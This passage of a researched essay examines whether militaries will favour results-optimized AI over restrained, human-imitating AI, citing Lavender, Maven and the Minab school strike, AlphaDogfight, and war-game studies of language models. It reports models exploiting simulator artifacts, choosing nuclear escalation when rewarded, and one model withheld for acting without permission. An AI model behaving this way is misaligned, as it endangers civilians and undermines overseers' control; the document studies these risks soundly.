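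The Israeli army denies this account, saying that it has no such kill list, that its systems only assist analysts, and that an analyst independently examines every target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can settle the facts without access to the systems. It still argues, based on the number of strikes, that the army used AI to speed up and expand its targeting rather than to refine it. It also repeats a claim from +972 that the army stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. If that is true, the army would know how many targets it had approved but much less about whom it had killed.

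The body count can be roughly compared with an Israeli intelligence database that was leaked later. In May 2025 it listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, most of them junior, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. The total death toll was then over 53,000. The 83% is the share of the dead who were not in the database, so it overstates the civilian share if the army killed fighters it never identified. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) quotes a retired Israeli general who saw "absolutely no connection" between the publicly announced figures and reality.

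A count of targets does not include the people who may be recruited later because of the bombing. One of the officers who described Lavender thought the bombing had made Israel safer in the short term by hurting Hamas, but less safe in the long run, because bereaved families would be easy to recruit ten years later.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, does more of the planning for a strike. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is ten times what had been possible before. In exercises,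 about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. According to Vision of Humanity, the army's next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. These figures measure speed and volume, so they can't confirm CSIS's belief that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians, but it couldn't settle the question because the military keeps secret which strikes relied on Maven.

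The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the first day's targets. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission counted 157 dead. According to Air Force Times, the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall separated the two by 2016. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody saw the analyst's note because the military's systems weren't connected.

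Reporters and officials disagree about AI's part in the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials who blamed the people who compiled the target list over many years. He argued that software might well have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search turned up the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports CNN's finding that the software used to develop targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. CNN's sources said that senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency".

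Later reports gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated images and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). By late October the Pentagon still hadn't published its inquiry.

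Most of these accounts are compatible. People had recorded the site wrongly, and a campaign that aimed for 1,000 targets in a day left little time to correct the record. AI probably contributed by making that pace possible and by leading some staff to believe wrongly that a machine was checking. The missiles struck the place planners had chosen, so the school would count as a success in a tally of targets hit.

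The broader results of a strike are hard to measure, and leaders may also have reasons to avoid measuring them. The military does have a procedure for assessing them. Cohen explains in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts first ask whether a strike hit and damaged its target, which took less than a week for the Minab strike. They normally then review all the intelligence and judge how the strike affected the wider mission, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. An official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it, but another source said that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The head of the agency that wrote the 2025 review later lost his job.

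Neither Lavender nor Maven is known to be outcome-optimized AI. Both learned to recognise patterns in data, and none of these accounts mentions training that rewarded them for the effects of strikes. The two systems are evidence of what armies count, and so of what armies might reward in a system that learned from results.

### Training on simulated wars

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and most armed forces have few wars to learn from. A simulator can run millions of battles without killing anyone and score each one immediately. In August 2020, a system built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights of a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

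Heron's system tended to attack head-on with its gun, which American pilots are not allowed to do in training because of the risk of collision. It also had exact information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in a real aircraft would not have. Some of its advantage therefore came from the simulator.

Optimization tends to make such errors worse. Suppose a system tests many plans, and the simulator's score for each is the plan's true value plus a random error. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the best-scoring of 10 plans will look better than it is by 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 1,000 by 3.2, and the best of a million by 4.9. Real plans differ in quality, so a longer search also finds better ones. But if true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan is still error.

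A bug in a simulator can do more damage than random error, because exploiting it may score higher than any sound plan. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to write software for a cable system that stops landing aircraft. Some programs braked so hard that the number for the force overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so they got excellent scores for landings that would have wrecked the plane.

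Engineers can find many tactical errors by testing in the real world. When DARPA moved its dogfighting AI to a real jet, its team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights. Strategy simulators cannot be tested this way. Their designers must specify when a rival government would back down or escalate, which nobody can reliably observe, and they have few real crises to check their guesses against. A system trained in such a simulator would learn to defeat the rival its designers assumed, even if the real one would act differently.

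### When tactical scores stand in for strategy

The third premise is strong for tactics but weak for strategy. Armies can measure hits quickly and often, and in Ukraine they have acted on those measurements within days. Officials mostly cannot measure deterrence or settlements, so they have to judge them by argument and experience.

Restraint can still lose out when results are hard to measure, because officials often substitute something they can measure, as Christiano predicted for AI in general. Their figures then include what restraint gives up but omit many of its benefits. Suppose one targeting system strikes 100 targets a week, and another skips the ten most doubtful and strikes 90. By weekly strikes, the second looks 10% worse. If the ten extra strikes drive away an ally or bring the enemy new recruits, the damage appears years later and nobody can trace it to the software. If the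 two systems started out equally common and commanders shifted their orders each week in proportion to these scores, the first would make up 99.6% of those in use within a year.

Governments can correct some of this by changing how they score results. Ukraine needed prisoners to exchange, so it gave drone crews points for capturing them, which the crews could earn the same day. An army could likewise deduct points for every civilian death, provided it had investigators who were free to count them. Escalation is harder to score. The harm from a nuclear war between two nuclear powers would outweigh every tactical success combined, but no such war has happened, so a system that learned only from past results would have no basis for learning to avoid one.

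## What human-like restraint is, and whether it costs military performance

An army that judges AI by hits or points will select against restraint only if restraint lowers those numbers. The fourth premise is that systems optimized for results beat imitation-grounded ones, partly because they shed restraint. This premise is hard to test as a single claim because soldiers hold back for several reasons, and some kinds of restraint reduce military performance far more than others.

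### Why soldiers hold back

An officer who doubts a warning loses time waiting for a second source. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s because a person may be too slow. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft that a more sceptical crew might have held fire on.

Some soldiers hold back because an order is unlawful. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, several soldiers refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a pilot, landed his helicopter between the troops and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Other soldiers hold back out of mercy, even when the law allows them to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers.

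Fear of death keeps pilots from colliding and infantry behind cover, but it also makes soldiers shoot too early. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine with no need to protect itself could hold its fire longer than a person. A system without this fear could therefore be more restrained in some situations and more reckless in others. Reluctance to escalate is mostly a matter for leaders, who may leave an attack unanswered because they fear what would follow.

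Armies have treated some of this restraint as a fault to train away. After the Second World War, the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of infantrymen had fired their weapons in a typical battle. Later historians doubted that he had the data to support this. By then, though, the US Army had replaced many of its bull's-eyes with man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when a soldier hit them.

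### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence instead of reporting an attack to his superiors. No other evidence arrived, and sunlight on high clouds turned out to have triggered the alarm.

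Passing on the warning would have scored well under Soviet protocol, so Petrov's decision not to do so fits the definition of restraint. But he was right by any score that counted whether missiles were really coming. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Some invented numbers illustrate his reasoning. If the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, an alarm is real about 9% of the time. If only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms always look that small, the chance that such an alarm is real drops to about 0.1%.

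Whether a 0.1% chance of attack is low enough to ignore depends on how the system's scoring weighs a missed attack against a false report. If a missed attack counts as 10,000 times worse, the system should still pass the warning on, but if it counts as only 100 times worse, the system should wait. To doubt a warning well, a system needs an accurate estimate of that chance and sensible weights for the two errors. Results-based training could in principle supply the estimate.

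An AI system meant to predict a surprise nuclear attack would have very little data to learn from. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nobody knows what the training data for such an attack would look like. If a system put the chance of an attack at 70%, nobody could check how reliable its estimates were. Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that tried to predict an American attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers had incentives to file reports, so they fed it worthless data.

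A system that imitated Soviet officers in general might not have done any better, and might well have reported an attack. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he thought it lucky that he was the one on shift.

### When people don't hold back

Atrocities are harder to reconcile with the idea that imitating people preserves restraint. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse the older men if they didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it.

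An AI that faithfully copied those men would have taken part in the killing most of the time. In the earlier formula, where β is the penalty for departing from human behaviour, a high β would have discouraged the AI from refusing. Imitation passes on only as much restraint as the people being copied had in that situation.

Language models, however, learn mainly from what people write, and most writing about Józefów or My Lai condemns the killers. A model that imitates this writing could be more restrained than the killers were. A model could also be less restrained than real people if its training text dwells on how to win.

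### A dogfight without fear

The best-known case of results-based training beating a military expert is Heron Systems' 5–0 win in DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight contest. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s one against one at close range, using only guns. The entries ranged from hand-written rules to systems built entirely on machine learning, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes another finalist's system.

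Heron trained its system by reinforcement learning. *AI Versus Ace* reports that the system had flown 4 billion dogfights, or roughly 12 years of combat experience. That would make each fight about a tenth of a second long, so 4 billion was more likely the number of times it chose a move. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the system's human opponent was an Air Force F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger.

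In earlier rounds against other AI systems, the AI's head-on attacks sometimes brought it within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Training rules forbid such attacks and normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart. Verdict reports that Banger said the doctrine taught to fighter pilots had not limited the AI.

The contest therefore seems to support both halves of the premise, since the optimized system won and used tactics that people avoid. But the comparison wasn't equal. The AI knew exactly where its opponent was, and DARPA's programme manager thought it might also have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulator, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*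 (2024) adds that the agents hadn't yet learned safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Heron's opponent was also a human, so the result doesn't show how an AI that had learned by copying pilots would have done.

The distance rule has a use in combat as well. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck the engine, the Center for Public Integrity points out. Suppose that a head-on attack destroys the enemy 60% of the time and one's own aircraft 20% of the time, while a cautious attack destroys the enemy 40% of the time and one's own aircraft 10%. If v is the cost of losing one's own aircraft, measured in enemy aircraft, the two attacks are worth

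head-on: 0.6 − 0.2v  
cautious: 0.4 − 0.1v

The head-on attack is better only if v, the value of one's own aircraft measured in enemy jets, is below 2. An air force that values a jet and its pilot at more than two enemy jets should prefer caution, but one flying cheap drones should attack head-on. The same fear of death that can be good judgement in a crewed aircraft can therefore be a handicap in an uncrewed one, even when the odds are the same.

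DARPA and the Air Force put the safety rules back when they moved to real aircraft. According to DARPA (2023), AI agents began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks in mock combat with a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base says the team practised defensive manoeuvres first and then nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet. That is twenty times the distance of the closest passes in the simulator. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA says the AI didn't break any of the training rules.

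These agents also learned from billions of simulated manoeuvres rather than from pilots' reports, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An outcome-optimized system can therefore keep to limits that people respect, if its developers build them in. The programme manager wouldn't say who won because the results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the rules reduced performance.

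In theory, a rule that forbids some actions can never raise the best possible score, since it only removes options. It leaves that score unchanged if the best option is still allowed. This reasoning depends on the opponent behaving the same with or without the rule, which is a reasonable assumption for a single dogfight but a doubtful one for a war, where enemies and allies respond to how an army fights.

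### Language models in war games

War games with language models test decisions at that higher level. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes 150 games, each covering 14 simulated days, run with five models from three starting situations. In each game, one model controlled all eight imaginary countries, and each country chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the course of a game.

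The model trained only to imitate human text behaved worst. It was a base version of GPT-4, with no further training on human preferences, and about 7% of the actions it chose were nuclear attacks. It was also erratic, and once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Of the four models that were further trained on human preferences, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in at most 0.21% of their actions. Training for a score can therefore add restraint if the score reflects what people approve of.

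Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from writing on international relations, which covers how states escalate more than how they stop. People who play similar games tend to be more cautious. If the suggestion is right, the models imitated this writing rather than the way people behave in crises.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis, playing 80 games in each version. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models matched the experts less closely.

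Some differences pointed towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon. But when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, so the models weren't imitating particular people very well. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a history of 1950s war games, in which replacing human players with computer models led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons.

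Simple instructions can greatly reduce how much a language model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, they didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so their experiment can't show whether the added restraint made the countries less successful.

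### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded who won 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, so a model could announce restraint and then attack.

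At least one side reached limited nuclear use or a higher rung in 95% of the games. That figure may slightly overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher rungs are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a random accident built into the game escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

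GPT-5.2's results come closest to testing the premise. In games without a deadline, it was the most restrained model. It crossed the threshold of limited nuclear use in 17% of these games and won none. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. Payne suspects that training on human preferences made it reluctant to escalate, but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He can't prove this from outside OpenAI. The β formula predicts something similar, because a large enough gap in reward outweighs any fixed tendency towards restraint.

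But Payne's rules penalised restraint. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a side won the game with five points of territory. There was no penalty for killing civilians. Players in one of the deadline scenarios were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of the scenarios' wording. The win rates are also very uncertain because there were only 21 games.

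### Text, training or the game

Two later experiments help separate the possible causes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in which launching a nuclear weapon always won and the enemy could not retaliate. He ran each condition 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese when its side was already winning easily. In an even contest, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

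The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In a separate test with the winning side, Touchent gave Sonnet the same question in English each time. It launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, which the question didn't mention. Touchent thinks this may come from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons. He couldn't inspect the training data, but the result is good evidence that some restraint comes from imitated text. Yet five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so such text in the training data evidently isn't enough.

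Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the incentive to escalate by asking eight models what a real country should do in 151 scenarios, with no score and no correct answer. They collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22% of answers. In 24% of these cases, a model given the same prompt five times chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers did not compare the models' answers with human answers.

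| Study | Amount of play | Did escalation pay? | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | Models saw no escalation score | At most 0.21% of actions for tuned models, about 7% for the base model |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 models, 80 games per version; 48 human teams | No best choice | Not an option |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Yes, it gained territory | Reached or passed that rung in 95% of games |
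| Touchent | 9 models, 30 runs per condition | Yes, launching always won | 0 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers | No score | Under 2% of escalation answers |

The figures from Payne and from Jensen and colleagues are closer than they look, because Payne's is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. An action that is rare in any one decision can become likely over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear, 47% of such games would include at least one nuclear decision. To reach 95% of games, the chance would have to be about 9% per decision.

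GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments, and its conduct ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to launching them in at least 93% of runs in every condition Touchent tried. Because the model was the same, the design of the games probably explains most of that range. But design can't explain why, in Touchent's even contest in English, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The text each model learned to imitate and its later training probably determine how much reward it takes to make the model launch.

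Developers have since released newer models, and none of these researchers trained a model to win the game it played. The experiments therefore show that models escalate more when escalating gives them an advantage, but they don't show that an optimized military system would beat a restrained one in a real crisis.

### When holding back helps to win

Real enemies respond to restraint in ways that these games mostly left out. Soldiers are more willing to surrender if they expect to live, and each surrender leaves one fewer soldier to fight. In June 1941 the German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers. German commanders came to believe that the order made Soviet units fight harder, and Hitler suspended it in May 1942. In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, the American-led coalition dropped leaflets promising good treatment, and took more than 80,000 Iraqi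 prisoners.

Reciprocity works in a similar way, because an army that spares prisoners gives the enemy a reason to spare the prisoners it takes. But reciprocity doesn't always serve an army's leaders. On quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing troops avoided killing one another for weeks at a time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that commanders ended these truces by ordering raids. Troops could fake a bombardment by aiming to miss, but a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties.

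The evidence on whether harming civilians backfires militarily is mixed. Luke Condra and colleagues estimated in 2010 that when international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, a typical incident led to about six extra insurgent attacks in an average district over the next six weeks. But Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it hadn't. He found that insurgent attacks fell by 24% more in the shelled villages, so brutality can work, at least locally and for a time.

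Allies can also turn a military success into a defeat. Britain and France were winning at Suez in 1956 when American financial pressure made them stop. And restraint can prevent an unforeseen catastrophe. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs favoured bombing the Soviet missile sites. He chose a naval blockade instead and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, a kind of concession that none of Payne's models ever made. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had battlefield nuclear weapons.

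These examples show that a score based on one battle can misjudge how much restraint reduces military performance, though they don't prove that restraint is generally an advantage. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for military language models, warns that optimizing purely for enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

### Benefits that arrive too late

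Training can reward restraint only if the benefit appears while the developers are still measuring results and they can trace it to the action that caused it.

| Benefit of holding back | When it appears | Could training register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | Seconds | Yes, if the simulator includes collisions |
| Taking a prisoner | The same day | Yes, if a capture earns points, as in Ukraine |
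| Fewer insurgent attacks | Weeks | Only with records that link attacks to earlier strikes |
| Enemies more willing to surrender | Months | Only by comparing whole campaigns |
| Avoiding a nuclear war | Possibly never visible | Not from experience |

Reinforcement learning often also discounts later rewards. A benefit of size B that arrives T steps after an action counts as

γᵀ × B

where γ, the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. With γ at 0.99 and one engagement per step, a benefit that arrives 500 engagements later counts for only 0.7% of its size. It must be about 150 times the immediate cost before the system learns to hold back. With γ at 0.999, it need only be about 1.7 times the cost. A seemingly small technical setting can therefore decide whether mercy is worth learning.

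Patience alone doesn't solve the problem, because chance also affects how campaigns turn out. Suppose restraint improves the result of a campaign by a hundredth of the normal variation between campaigns. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, developers would need about 80,000 campaigns fought with restraint and 80,000 without. No army has fought that many, so the campaigns would have to be simulated. Restraint would improve the simulated results only if the designers had made enemies more willing to surrender to an army that spares its prisoners.

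## Whether military buyers choose results, obedience or both

The fifth premise is that security buyers will choose whichever system scores best. This is false if they care more about something else, most likely obedience. An army might then reject optimized systems even if they win more battles than restrained ones.

### Cowen's argument about obedience

The economist Tyler Cowen made the case for obedience in "Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure", a March 2026 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that in biology a trait can spread even though it harms those who carry it or live with it. Women who prefer "cads", for example, may have sons who also sleep around and pass on their mothers' genes, so the preference can survive even though cads make bad partners. Cowen thinks nothing comparable happens with AI. A model "reproduces" when satisfied customers pay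 for the next version, so consumers select for usefulness and flattery.

Militaries want models that help them kill people, and Cowen accepts that such models will attract money. But he thinks armies also value obedience "to an extreme degree", so their AI will evolve to follow orders. In his view, the danger comes much more from evil or deeply mistaken people giving the orders than from the tendencies of the models. Apart from this danger, he calls the selection pressures on AI relatively benign, and he suggests that a larger consumer sector could be a useful counterweight to the military one.

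Cowen presents this as his own model of the military and offers no evidence for it. It is plausible, because armies spend months drilling obedience into recruits, and a weapon that ignores orders may kill its own side. His argument is also a version of domestication, since generals would select AI for obedience as breeders select animals for tameness.

His distinction between consumers and soldiers is less clear than it looks. The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, is meant for about three million military and civilian staff, most of whom use it for office work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said people using Maven, the American targeting system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Consumers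 choose chatbots in much the same way. If officers prefer the model that praises their plans, an army could also end up selecting for flattery, which is more dangerous when the user is a commander than when the user is a shopper.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The best evidence of what the American military rewards is a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who reports progress every month, and told the department's AI office to measure how fast each project put its systems into use.

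The AI office must also measure each system's usage and "mission impact". The department will rely "principally" on these measures to decide which systems get more money and which to drop. This is close to what the fifth premise predicts, because buyers keep whatever scores well. However, the strategy doesn't define mission impact, which could mean targets destroyed or hours of paperwork saved. Judging systems by usage also favours popularity more than results in battle.

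The published text includes no measure of how often a system exceeds its orders, which matters if obedience and results conflict. Suppose in 100 missions system A hits 90 targets and exceeds its orders three times, while system B hits 84 and exceeds them once. A buyer who counts both should choose A only if one breach is less bad than losing three hits. An air force that fears shooting down its own aircraft might consider a breach as bad as losing 50 hits and choose B. If the official measure covers only hits, A ranks higher however serious the air force considers a breach.

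Hegseth also wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is harder to reconcile with Cowen's view. He didn't define alignment, but the term "imperfectly aligned" usually describes a system that sometimes does things its users don't intend. An army that valued obedience to an extreme degree would be reluctant to accept that risk to save a few months.

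Under the strategy, staff must also remove "blockers", including rules on testing and certification, and weigh risks as if the country were at war. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. New models must reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how they behave under orders. Hegseth made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

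Frequent updates also affect the strength of selection. In the earlier invented comparison, a peacetime security contest had one round every two years and a consumer market had one every month. If the Pentagon really reconsidered its suppliers with each month's new models, its rounds would be as frequent as the market's. So far it has moved more slowly. It began dropping Anthropic in March and had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies by September, according to Michael. If each round took six months, an advantage of about 0.34 per round would match the invented market's advantage of 0.05 per month.

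Two of the seven projects come closer to a demand for outcome-optimized AI. Ender's Foundry is meant to build better simulations and connect them to development and operations through feedback loops. Reinforcement learning needs that kind of environment, although the strategy doesn't say whether anyone will train systems in it. Project Grant aims to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Deterrence is among the hardest military goals to measure, so the project may well rely on a proxy, such as how a rival moves its ships after each show of force.

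Hegseth also banned models with ideological "tuning", and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy never mentions ethical use but doesn't revoke the department's long-standing preference for human control over weapons. Some of the hurry predates this administration. The article says the strategy has much in common with its 2023 predecessor, which also emphasised adopting commercial models quickly.

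### "Steerable, and controllable"

In June 2026, five months after Hegseth's strategy, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 put more weight on obedience. The White House wants the AI that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells the agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities. A reliable system performs as required without failing, and a robust one keeps working in unexpected conditions. Steerability concerns who sets the system's objectives, and controllability concerns whether people can monitor and correct it.

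These are mostly the qualities of a good subordinate, which supports Cowen. A system that pursued a high score by means its commander had ruled out would fail on steerability, and one that hid what it was doing would fail on controllability. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for similar faults. The model was more capable than its predecessors but went ahead without permission. As written, NSPM-11 would have required a Pentagon official to reject it too.

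The four qualities don't include restraint or favour either kind of training. The memorandum's request for AI "optimized for their intended use" is ordinary purchasing language that would fit a translation program as well as a drone. Developers can make a model steerable by having it imitate people who follow instructions or by rewarding it for carrying out instructions, and they usually do both.

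NSPM-11 also directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, and to build their own only when security or the mission requires it. To that extent Cowen's counterweight already exists, because armies start from models that companies built largely for civilians. Companies then adjust those models for military customers, and in 2025 one company disagreed with the Pentagon about how far to adjust them.

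### The dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. Its contract allowed uses that the commercial contract did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

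That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen when they wrote the existing laws.

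On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

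Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3, under two laws. On March 4 Michael still emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but no agreement followed.

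OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Its contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it also prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automating the most serious decisions. After public criticism, the company added stronger wording on surveillance in early March.

| Subject | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's contract, as OpenAI described it |
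|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security uses | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, safety software that OpenAI runs in the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

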